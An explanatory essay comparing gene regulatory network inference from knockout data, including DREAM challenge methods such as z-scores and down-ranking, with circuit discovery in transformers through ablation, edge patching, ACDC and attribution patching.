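# What gene regulatory network inference teaches about finding circuits in neural networks

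## What do a gene network and a neural circuit have in common?

A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes in a cell control which others. Biologists have tried to draw such maps on a large scale since about 2000, when instruments for measuring the activity of many genes at once came into use (Hegde, Nguyen and Cheng, *Machine Learning Methods for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, 2025). A common way to find out what a gene controls is to switch it off and see which other genes respond.

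Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now work on a similar problem in trained neural networks. They disable or replace internal parts of a network to find out which ones produce a given behaviour, and they call those parts, together with the connections between them, a circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning as one of the field's aims. Biologists and interpretability researchers both end up with a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, and both use interventions to infer which arrows are important. The biologists have roughly two decades' more experience of how that inference goes wrong.

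### Genes, expression and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. For many genes, the cell then uses the RNA to build a protein. A gene's expression is how active it is, which biologists usually measure by the amount of its RNA. Some proteins, called transcription factors, bind to nearby DNA and help control when and how genes turn on or off (National Cancer Institute, *transcription factor* entry). Since a transcription factor is the product of a gene, one gene can raise or lower the expression of another. In the graph of a gene network, each gene is a node and each such influence is a directed edge.

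*From Knockouts to Networks* (Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente, 2010) defines a directed edge as a causal effect of one gene on another that no other gene in the network mediates. By this definition, an edge need not mean that a protein touches DNA. Gene A might encode an enzyme that produces a small molecule, which then switches on gene B. In a study that measures only RNA, this whole chain would appear as a single edge, A→B. An edge is therefore direct only relative to what the study measures.

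To see what a gene does, a biologist can delete it (a knockout) or merely reduce its activity (a knockdown), let the cell settle, and measure the other genes. The settling matters because gene activity is a balance between production and decay. When a transcription factor activates a gene, the concentration of the gene's product climbs and then levels off at a steady state, as Singh, Bhattacharya and Raman (2026), in *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, describe. Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, simulate the process with an equation for the expression xᵢ of each gene i:

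change in xᵢ per unit of time = σ(αᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼ) − ℓᵢxᵢ + noise

Here αᵢ sets how much RNA gene i makes without any regulators, βⱼᵢ is how strongly gene j acts on gene i, and ℓᵢ is the RNA's decay rate. The S-shaped function σ keeps production between zero and a maximum. A knockout of gene j holds xⱼ at zero, while a knockdown can be modeled by lowering αⱼ. The other genes then settle into new steady states, and the change in each gene's level is the effect of the perturbation on that gene.

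Pinna and colleagues give a small example of such data, simulated for the DREAM challenges, a series of network inference competitions. In the undisturbed five-gene network, gene 1's expression level is 0.14. It rises to 0.68 when gene 2 is knocked out, so gene 2 very probably represses gene 1, directly or through another gene. Gene 5 is harder to interpret. Its level is 0.14 in the undisturbed network and between 0.02 and 0.09 when any one of the other four genes is knocked out. Those four genes might each activate gene 5, or noise might have made the single undisturbed reading too high.

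Real gene networks are sparse and contain loops. Aguirre and colleagues reanalysed a large screen in a human cell line and found that only 41% of 5,247 perturbations measurably changed the cell's gene expression. In 3.1% of all ordered pairs of genes, the first gene affected the second, and in 2.4% of those pairs the second also affected the first.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a set of parts that communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream is a long list of numbers at each token's position, which begins as an encoding of that token. Each layer reads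 from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, whatever an early head adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues use "virtual weights" to measure the strength of the connection between any two layers, however far apart. They multiply the matrix the earlier layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix the later layer uses to read from it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers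 therefore also draw edges between components in non-adjacent layers.

The number of edges grows quickly with the number of layers and heads. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in it, of which 28,512 run from one head to another. Those 28,512 come from 66 ways to pick an earlier and a later layer, 144 pairs of heads for each choice, and three edges per pair, because the later head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies. The count depends only on the model's architecture, so an untrained network of the same shape would have just as many edges.

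A circuit is a small part of that graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Conmy and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a number above 17. Their algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

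Heads and layers may not be the right nodes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that neural networks do not naturally divide into these parts, because a single head can respond to several unrelated things. This is much less of a problem for biologists who use genes as nodes.

### Direct and total effect on three nodes

Let A, B and C be three genes, or three components in successive layers of a transformer. In a cascade, A acts on B and B acts on C: A→B→C. A feed-forward loop is the same chain with an added direct edge, A→C. Suppose that A normally has the value 1 and that B = 2A. In the cascade let C = 3B, and in the feed-forward loop let C = 3B + A. Setting A or B to zero then gives these values:

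| | Cascade | Feed-forward loop |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | B = 2, C = 6 | B = 2, C = 7 |
| A set to 0 | B = 0, C = 0 | B = 0, C = 0 |
| B set to 0 | C = 0 | C = 1 |

The total effect of A on C is the change in C when A changes and everything else is free to respond. In the feed-forward loop, removing A takes C from 7 to 0, a total effect of −7. The direct effect is the change in C when A changes but B stays at its original value of 2. C then falls only from 7 to 6, a direct effect of −1. The indirect effect, which passes through B, is the change in C when A stays at 1 but B drops to 0, its value without A. C then falls from 7 to 1, an indirect effect of −6. In the cascade, the total effect of A on C is −6 and the direct effect is zero.

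These definitions come from the general theory of causation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, points out that holding all intermediate variables fixed cuts every path from A to C except the edge between them. In a linear system like the one above, the direct effect per unit of A is the coefficient on that edge, whatever value B is held at.

In a nonlinear system, the direct effect depends on the values at which the rest of the system is held. Suppose instead that C = A × B, with A at 1 and B at 2 when nothing is disturbed, so C is 2. Removing A while holding B at 2 brings C to 0, and so does removing B while holding A at 1. The direct and indirect effects are each −2, but they don't add up to the total effect, which is also −2. If we start from the state without A, where B is also 0, and switch A on while holding B at 0, C stays at 0, so the direct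 effect is zero. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only together with aspirin. Gene regulation and transformers are both nonlinear, so a claim about a direct effect in either is incomplete without the values at which the rest of the system was held.

A knockout measures total effects, because all the other genes are free to respond, but the biologist wants to draw edges only for direct effects. In the simulated networks of Aguirre and colleagues, 98.5% of all effects above a small threshold travelled through at least one intermediate gene. Researchers call it a cascade error when an inference method mistakes a direct effect for an indirect one or the reverse. *Detection of network motifs using three-way ANOVA* illustrates this error on the feed-forward loop and other patterns. The two graphs in the table are easy to confuse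 because in both, the loss of A disturbs B and C, and the loss of B disturbs C. Only the sizes of the responses differ, and noise can hide that difference. Whether even perfect data could distinguish the graphs is a question of what statisticians call identifiability.

Interpretability researchers can measure both total and direct effects. They can ablate a component, replacing its output with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. They can also use activation patching, which substitutes the component's output on a different text, called the counterfactual input. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that these interventions measure a total effect as long as the later layers are free to respond. To measure a direct effect, the researcher records B on the original prompt, changes A, and puts the recorded B back. Edge patching does this for a single connection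 by replacing only what A passes to C. Pearl noted that the equivalent experiment on people would require testing the same individuals with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. The same problem arises with cells, because sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, but researchers can run the same prompt through a neural network repeatedly.

Another difference is that the feed-forward loop is an empirical finding in gene networks but is built into the transformer architecture. Singh and colleagues report that it appears in hundreds of gene systems in the bacterium *E. coli*, where it can filter signals or generate pulses. In a transformer, any three components in successive layers form a feed-forward loop because every forward edge is present. A cascade A→B→C in a transformer can therefore only mean that the edge A→C carries nothing important for the behaviour under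 study.

### The two problems side by side

Little published work compares the two problems directly, so the correspondences in the following table are inferred from separate literatures. McGrath and colleagues come close to a comparison when they call the difficulties of causal analysis in neural networks "almost the opposite" of those elsewhere. In a neural network, the researcher knows every parameter of the causal model, can intervene quickly and can read every variable at once, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

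| | Gene regulatory network | Neural circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Genes | Components, such as attention heads and MLP layers |
| Edges | Influence of one gene on another with no measured gene in between | Output of one component entering the input of a later one |
| Intervention | Knockout or knockdown | Ablation, activation patching or edge patching |
| Measurement | Expression of all genes at the new steady state | Usually one score computed from the model's output |
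| Noise | Variation between cells, measurement error | None for a fixed input and replacement value; results vary with the choice of both |
| Cycles | Common | None within a single pass through the network |
| Wiring known beforehand | No, or only in part | Yes |
| Cost per experiment | Roughly $170 per gene in a well-powered genome-wide screen | One pass through the network per edge, or seconds for approximate scores of all edges |

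*PerturbPlan* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it would take to properly redo a well-known Perturb-seq screen of about 10,000 genes. Perturb-seq disables different genes in a large pool of cells and then reads each cell's RNA. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in expression, the screen would need 13.9 million cells and cost $1.7 million at 2025 prices. The original had only about 200 cells per gene. Prices may fall a good deal. *Perturb-Multimodal* describes a way of loading more cells at once that should cost less than one cent per cell, excluding sequencing.

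In neural networks, *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that exact edge patching requires one forward pass (one run of the model) per edge. A gradient-based approximation requires two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that computing approximate scores for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small took 1.6 seconds, using 100 examples on a single graphics processor. An interpretability researcher who distrusts a result can therefore rerun the analysis on new prompts the same afternoon, whereas few biologists can repeat a genome-wide screen as easily.

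Two of the differences affect what a recovered graph means. One is that a knockout study measures every gene, whereas circuit discovery usually scores one output. If A, B and C are genes, knocking out A shows what happens to both B and C. If they are components of a neural network and C is the output, ablating A gives only the change in C, which doesn't show whether B played a part. Researchers could read every activation, but they score one output because they are asking about a particular behaviour, not the whole network.

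The other difference is in the edges. In biology an edge either exists or does not, at least for a given cell type and set of conditions, whereas in a transformer nearly all forward edges exist and researchers ask which ones matter for a behaviour. Both fields use thresholds, but for different purposes. Pinna and colleagues rank possible edges by their confidence that each one is real, and a badly chosen cutoff gives a wrong answer about which edges exist. Conmy and colleagues delete an edge when removing it changes the model's output by less than an amount the researcher chooses. A lower cutoff generally leaves more edges in the circuit, and the model's wiring alone cannot show which version is correct.

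## How is a gene network inferred from knockouts?

The simplest way to turn knockout data into a graph is to draw an arrow from each deleted gene to every gene whose expression changed. Because knockouts measure total effects, this graph mixes indirect effects with direct ones. *How to reconstruct a large genetic network from n gene perturbations* (Wagner, 2001) describes separating the two as the core task of network reconstruction, and proposes an algorithm that looks for the sparsest graph that accounts for every observed effect. According to the Wagner Lab's *Research* page, the algorithm can handle several thousand genes in seconds on a desktop computer.

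Nine years later, Pinna and colleagues combined this kind of pruning with a statistical treatment of noise. Their algorithm came first among 19 entrants in the 100-gene knockout contest of DREAM4, the 2009 round of the DREAM challenges.

### The simulated data

The DREAM organisers simulated their data because biologists know even the best-studied real networks only in part. The simulator, which Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano (2011), in *GeneNetWeaver*, describe, cuts pieces out of the known regulatory networks of *E. coli* and yeast and gives each gene i two equations:

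change in RNA per unit of time = mᵢ · fᵢ(y) − λᵢxᵢ

change in protein per unit of time = rᵢxᵢ − λ′ᵢyᵢ

Here xᵢ is the gene's RNA level, yᵢ is its protein level, mᵢ is its maximum transcription rate, rᵢ is the rate at which its RNA yields protein, and the two λs are decay rates. The function fᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the levels of the proteins that regulate the gene. A simulated knockout sets mᵢ to zero, and a knockdown halves it. Contestants saw the RNA levels but not the protein levels.

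*Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) reports on DREAM3, a contest held in 2008. It had five networks each of 10, 50 and 100 genes. For every network, contestants received the steady-state level of each gene in the undisturbed network, after each single knockout and after each single knockdown. They also received time courses of the network's response to a disturbance. DREAM4 provided similar data for networks of 10 and 100 genes, but its networks contained cycles, unlike those in DREAM3, and its noise was more realistic.

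Each entry was a list of all possible edges, ranked by confidence. At each point in the list, the organisers calculated the precision (the share of edges so far that are real) and the recall (the share of all real edges found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the AUPR, which is 1 for a perfect list. The 100-gene networks of DREAM3 had between 119 and 551 real edges out of 9,900 possible, so a random list would have an AUPR of about 0.01 to 0.06. The organisers also computed the AUROC, the area under a curve of true positives against false positives, which is about 0.5 for a random list. They converted both areas into p-values by comparing them with those of 100,000 random lists, then combined the p-values into an overall score in which one extra point means a p-value ten times smaller.

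### Scoring each possible edge

Pinna and colleagues illustrate the knockout data with this five-gene example:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Gene 1 knocked out | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Gene 2 knocked out | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Gene 3 knocked out | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
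| Gene 4 knocked out | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gene 5 knocked out | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Let xᵢⱼ be the level of gene j after the knockout of gene i, and x₀ⱼ its undisturbed level. The most obvious score for the edge i→j is the deviation:

Dᵢⱼ = |xᵢⱼ − x₀ⱼ|

For the edge 2→1, the deviation is |0.68 − 0.14| = 0.54, by far the largest in the table. But genes differ greatly in their normal levels, and a change of 0.1 is proportionally larger in gene 1 than in gene 2. Dividing by the undisturbed level gives a normalised deviation, Dᵢⱼ/x₀ⱼ, but this inflates the scores of edges into gene 3, whose undisturbed level is only 0.01. The edge 5→3 scores 8 and 4→3 scores 7, both well above the 3.9 of 2→1, although the changes behind them are small enough to be noise.

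The score that Pinna and colleagues chose for DREAM4 is a z-score, which measures how unusual a reading is for that gene:

zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all the readings of gene j. There is only one reading of each gene per knockout, so the noise cannot be estimated from repeats. The other knockouts serve as a substitute. Most knockouts leave most genes alone, so in a large network μⱼ should be close to the gene's normal level and σⱼ should mostly reflect noise.

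In the example, gene 1 has a mean of 0.207 and a standard deviation of 0.218 over its six readings, so z₂₁ = (0.68 − 0.207)/0.218 = 2.17. The three scores rank some of the edges quite differently (the z-scores are shown without their signs):

| Edge | Deviation | Normalised deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2→1 | 0.54 | 3.9 | 2.17 |
| 3→5 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5→2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
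| 5→3 | 0.08 | 8.0 | 1.45 |
| 4→3 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 1.18 |

The z-score also helps with gene 5, which seemed to fall whenever any other gene was knocked out. Its mean level is 0.06, and it stays within 0.9 standard deviations of that mean in each of the other four knockouts. The undisturbed reading of 0.14 is the unusual one, at 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If a method subtracts the undisturbed level, an error in that single reading affects its estimate of every edge that points to gene 5.

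Five genes are too few for this method. With six readings, no z-score can exceed about 2.2 however strong the effect, and the zero from a gene's own knockout distorts its mean. With 101 readings, the limit is 10. This may partly explain why the plain deviation did best on the 10-gene networks of DREAM3, with an average AUPR of 0.70 against 0.67 for the z-score. On the 100-gene networks, the z-score did better, with 0.61 against 0.56 for the plain deviation. A variant that computes z-scores from the deviations did about as well there, at 0.62.

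### Down-ranking edges that a longer path could explain

The z-scores say nothing about whether an effect is direct. For that, Pinna and colleagues turn the scores into a graph and look at its paths:

1. Keep every edge whose score, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold t.
2. Find the groups of genes in which each gene can reach every other by following arrows, and merge each group into a single node. The merged graph has no cycles.
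3. Mark an edge i→j as unnecessary if i and j are in different groups and a path of at least two steps also leads from i's group to j's group.
4. Add a constant c to the score of every other edge in the graph, so that its new score is |zᵢⱼ| + c. The constant is large enough to put these edges above all the rest.

An unnecessary edge keeps its old score but moves down the list, which is why the step is called down-ranking. The algorithm merges cycles because every gene in a cycle affects every other. Several different sets of edges could then explain the same effects, and the order of deletion would determine which set survives, so the algorithm leaves all edges within a cycle unchanged.

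With a threshold of 1, the five-gene example yields only 2→1, 5→3 and 4→3, and there is nothing to down-rank. A threshold of 0.6 is much too low for real use, but it shows the merging. It adds 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 4→5, so genes 1 and 2 form one cycle and genes 3 and 5 another. After merging, one arrow runs from {1, 2} to {3, 5} and another from 4 to {3, 5}. No path has two steps, so there is still nothing to down-rank. If knocking out gene 4 had also changed gene 1, a path would run from 4 through {1, 2} to {3, 5}, and the algorithm would down-rank 4→3 and 4→5.

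Either of those edges could still be real. The rule treats every possible feed-forward loop as a cascade. Pinna and colleagues accept that feed-forward loops are unusually common in biological networks, but argue that simple chains still far outnumber them, so down-ranking the shortcut should be right more often than wrong. The rule will wrongly down-rank some real edges, and even perfect knockout data might not settle whether those edges exist.

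On the 100-gene networks of DREAM3, down-ranking raised the average AUPR of the z-score from 0.614 to 0.660 at one of the thresholds tested, and somewhat further at the best one. Down-ranking at a lower threshold reduced it to 0.604. The AUROC hardly changed, and on the 10-gene networks down-ranking made almost no difference. On 1,000 networks simulated for the same paper, the AUPR rose only from 0.591 to 0.596.

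In DREAM4 the choice of threshold mattered more than the winning team had expected. Their submission had an average AUPR of 0.373 over the five networks, against 0.360 without down-ranking, and down-ranking made the result worse on two of them. A different threshold would have given 0.426, but the team could learn this only after the organisers released the true networks. They won narrowly, with an overall score of 71.6 against the runner-up's 71.3 (Sławek and Arodź, 2013, *ENNET*).

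Schaffter and colleagues doubt that the second step contributes much. They ran the full algorithm and the plain z-score on forty simulated networks of 500 genes and found no significant difference between them. They think this is because an indirect effect is almost always weaker than the direct effects it passes through, so ranking by z-score already tends to put it lower. They expect down-ranking to help more where a cascade amplifies the signal.

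One improvement is to compare the strength of the edges before removing any. TRANSWESD, a related method that came third in the same contest, removes an edge only if every step of the alternative path is better supported than the edge, and if the path has the same overall sign, activating or repressing. *Reconstruction of large-scale regulatory networks based on perturbation graphs and transitive reduction* (Pinna, Heise and colleagues, 2013) tested variants of both methods on simulated networks of 5,000 genes. Accounting for edge strength helped a great deal, while accounting for signs made little difference. Searching only for two-step paths was often enough.

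### A winning noise model that stopped fitting

The winners of DREAM3 had not tried to separate direct from indirect effects at all. Yip, Alexander and colleagues (2010), in *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks*, concentrated on the noise. They assumed that each reading is a true level plus a random error from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a spread σ that does not depend on the gene. The probability that a deviation is more than noise is then

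Pᵢⱼ = 2Φ(|xᵢⱼ − x₀ⱼ| / σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difficulty is that σ has to come from pairs of genes with no regulation between them, and those pairs are what the method is supposed to find. Yip and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates and repeat three steps. They set aside all pairs whose deviation would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, re-estimate σ from the remaining pairs, and re-estimate each gene's normal level by averaging over the knockouts that don't seem to affect it. This last step deals with the problem of the single unreliable undisturbed reading.

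They placed edges with a probability above 0.99 at the top of their list. For one of the 100-gene *E. coli* networks, this first batch had 410 edges, including 101 of the 125 real ones. They then fitted differential equations to the time courses to look for regulation that single knockouts had missed. On the same network, the next five batches, most of them from these equations, added 1,935 predictions, of which 12 were correct. The complete procedure took about 78 hours on a computing cluster for the 100-gene networks, nearly all of it on the equations.

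Yip and colleagues came first at all three network sizes. On 100 genes, the runner-up's overall score was 45.4, while the winners' score corresponded to a p-value too small for the organisers' software to represent. The winners' AUPR on the five networks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, and the runner-up's from 0.16 to 0.25. But a plain z-score, which Prill and colleagues tried on the same data, would have come second on 10 genes, first on 50 and joint first on 100. Prill and colleagues attributed the winners' success mainly to the handling of noise, and warned that the z-score worked so well partly because simple Gaussian noise dominated the data.

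The lack of a test for indirect effects caused errors. In one 10-gene yeast network, gene 1 represses gene 4 and gene 4 represses gene 9. Yip and colleagues' top ten predictions included nine of the ten real edges, but had 1→9 instead of 4→9. Down-ranking edges that an indirect path could explain might not have corrected this, because the path through gene 4 can explain 1→9 only if 4→9 also passes the threshold.

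For DREAM4, the organisers added random fluctuations in transcription and translation, and modelled the measurement error on that of microarrays, the instruments then in common use. Pinna and colleagues observed that the typical deviation was about the same for every gene in DREAM3 but grew with the gene's normal level in DREAM4. With this noise, a method that uses one σ for all genes will find too many effects on highly expressed genes and too few on the others. A z-score adjusts for this because it uses a separate σⱼ for each gene. When Schaffter and colleagues ran the method of Yip and colleagues on the 100-gene DREAM4 data, it scored 57.1 and would have come seventh. They attribute this result partly to the changed noise.

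An algorithm that fits differential equations, one of the best in DREAM2, also did poorly on the DREAM4 data. Pinna and colleagues ran it and got an average AUPR of 0.03. The DREAM2 data, unlike the DREAM4 data, had no added noise.

### Methods that need no knockouts

Systematic knockouts are impractical in many organisms and unethical in humans. Most inference methods therefore use expression data from many samples, taken for example from different patients or growth conditions, where the causes of the differences between samples are unknown.

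One family of methods looks for pairs of genes whose levels vary together. Correlation detects linear relationships. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one gene's level reduces uncertainty about another's, also detects nonlinear ones. Both measures are symmetric, so neither shows which gene regulates which. CLR, a widely used method, compares each pair's mutual information with the usual values for those two genes, so that a gene loosely related to everything does not dominate the ranking. ARACNE examines triples of genes and deletes the weakest link in each triangle, because in a chain A→B→C, A and C cannot share more information than A and B do, or than B and C do. Like down-ranking, this can remove a real edge from a feed-forward loop.

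Sparse regression tries to predict each gene from all of its possible regulators at once. For a target gene j, a common version chooses the coefficients βᵢⱼ that minimise

Σₛ (xⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ − Σᵢ βᵢⱼxᵢ⁽ˢ⁾)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢⱼ|

where s runs over the samples. The penalty λ pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the regulators that remain become the predicted edges. TIGRESS is one method of this type. Regression can also be combined with knockouts. Shojaie, Jauhiainen and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring Regulatory Networks by Combining Perturbation Screens and Steady State Gene Expression*, use knockouts to work out which genes lie upstream of which, then run a sparse regression on separate, undisturbed samples to choose among the upstream genes.

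GENIE3 replaces the linear equation with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data. It fits one forest per target gene and ranks the possible regulators by how much they improve the prediction. The trees can represent thresholds and regulators that act only in combination. GENIE3 won the DREAM4 contest for data without targeted knockouts, with an AUPR between 0.15 and 0.23 on its five 100-gene networks. It cannot use information about which gene was deleted in each sample, as Smetz points out in a master's thesis on extending it. Sławek and Arodź's ENNET ranks regulators with a similar collection of small trees, then uses the deletion information by multiplying each score by a knockout z-score. It reached an overall score of 87.7 on the DREAM4 knockout data, compared with the contest winner's 71.6, though Sławek and Arodź had the advantage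 of working after the contest ended.

The two kinds of data also lead to different mistakes. In the tests by Schaffter and colleagues, methods based on knockouts tended to add a false edge A→C to a cascade A→B→C. CLR, ARACNE and GENIE3 made this mistake less often, but when one gene regulated two others, they tended to add a false edge between the two targets, because their levels rise and fall together. Knockouts avoid that error because deleting one target leaves the other unchanged.

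## How is a circuit found in a neural network?

Conmy and colleagues noticed that published circuit studies followed much the same workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, choose a metric for it and decide which parts of the network to treat as nodes. They then repeatedly patch nodes and edges and discard those with little effect on the metric.

The best-known example is indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

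### The counterfactual prompt

The replacement values come from a second prompt paired with the original. Wang and colleagues made the second prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical but no longer has a right answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed only the second "John", for example to "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers.

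The choice of which words to change in a prompt limits what patching can find. GPT-2 computes each position in the text from that position and earlier ones only. If two prompts are the same up to the second "John", the model's activations before that word are also the same, and patching them changes nothing. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes heads that act at the word just after the first "John". A researcher who changes only the second "John" cannot detect what those heads do there, however many prompts the dataset has.

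### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, starting from the output. They used path patching, a form of edge patching that replaces what one head sends to a chosen target. The signal may travel straight through the residual stream or through MLPs, but not through other heads. An edge in their circuit is therefore direct only in the sense that it skips other heads.

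They began by patching the path from each head to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference strongly, and two in layers 10 and 11 lowered it. The three helpful heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it, so Wang and colleagues named them name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8 that steer their attention away from "John". They patched the inputs of those four and found earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Together these heads find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Disabling all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

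### The patching score and its cost

To automate the search, researchers give every edge a score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the counterfactual prompt, and Mₑ is the value edge e carries on a given prompt. Y is the logit difference when the model runs on x with a given value of Mₑ on the edge. The last term is the logit difference without patching. If that is 3.5 and patching the edge lowers it to 2.9, the edge's score is −0.6.

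After the patch, the model recomputes the receiving component and everything that depends on it. The score of an edge A→B therefore includes effects through every route from B to the output, and only an edge that ends at the output has a score that measures just a direct effect on the output. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting from the counterfactual prompt and restoring one clean value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching in the counterfactual value tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring the clean value tests whether it is sufficient.

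The final score of an edge is usually its average over all the prompts, although the scores for single prompts can vary a great deal. For N prompts:

Ŝ(e) = (1/N) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scoring takes two forward passes for each edge on each prompt. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, 1,000 prompts would require about 65 million passes. Storing the result of each clean run halves this to over 32 million. Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes longer.

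### ACDC removes one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, does not score all the edges separately. It starts with the whole graph and cuts it down:

1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its counterfactual value. Leave all earlier removals in place.
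3. Compare the predictions of the reduced graph H with those of the full model G. If the removal has increased the difference by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree exactly. An edge goes if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

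Researchers who down-rank an edge in a gene network assume that a longer path explains its effect. In a neural network, ACDC tests this assumption by rerunning the model without the edge.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion. If two heads do the same job, it can delete whichever it tests first and then keep the other because the model now depends on it. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing changed the result. ACDC also missed the two heads that lower the logit difference on the task with Mary and John. The researchers could not recover these heads at all with the logit difference as the measure, and recovered them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds. ACDC also still takes a lot of compute, since it needs a run of the model for each edge it tests.

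### Gradients in place of experiments

Neel Nanda proposed a much cheaper approximation in 2023, attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into an automatic method for edges, known as edge attribution patching or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated score is

Ŝ(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥY

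The first factor is the difference between u's output on the counterfactual prompt and on the clean one. The second is the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes with small changes to v's input. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient at every component, so 1,000 prompts take 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes instead of tens of millions.

The estimate would be exact if the logit difference changed linearly as the patch took effect. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with a component's output a until a reaches 1, then stays flat. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, patching lowers the logit difference by 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

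Hanna and colleagues dealt with this problem by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts. They blend the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input, and average over m steps:

Ŝ(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥY(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

This variant is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If a moves evenly from 0 to 3 in the example, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Ten steps give −0.9, which is closer to the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so in theory EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP.

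EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as the score. This fails with plain EAP because the gradient comes from the unpatched model, whose divergence from itself is zero and has a zero gradient.

In tests on six tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that averaging the gradient, as EAP-IG does, did not consistently reduce the total error compared with EAP, and both methods had large errors. EAP-IG's scores did correlate better with the exact scores, and it was better at identifying roughly the top 50 edges. Some of the gradients it averages are also computed at blends of two prompts, which are states that never occur in normal use.

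*When Attribution Patching Lies* examines where the error of the simpler method comes from. If δ is the change in a component's output, the error is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature at the patched component is a poor guide to it, and using that curvature as a correction made the estimates worse than no correction.

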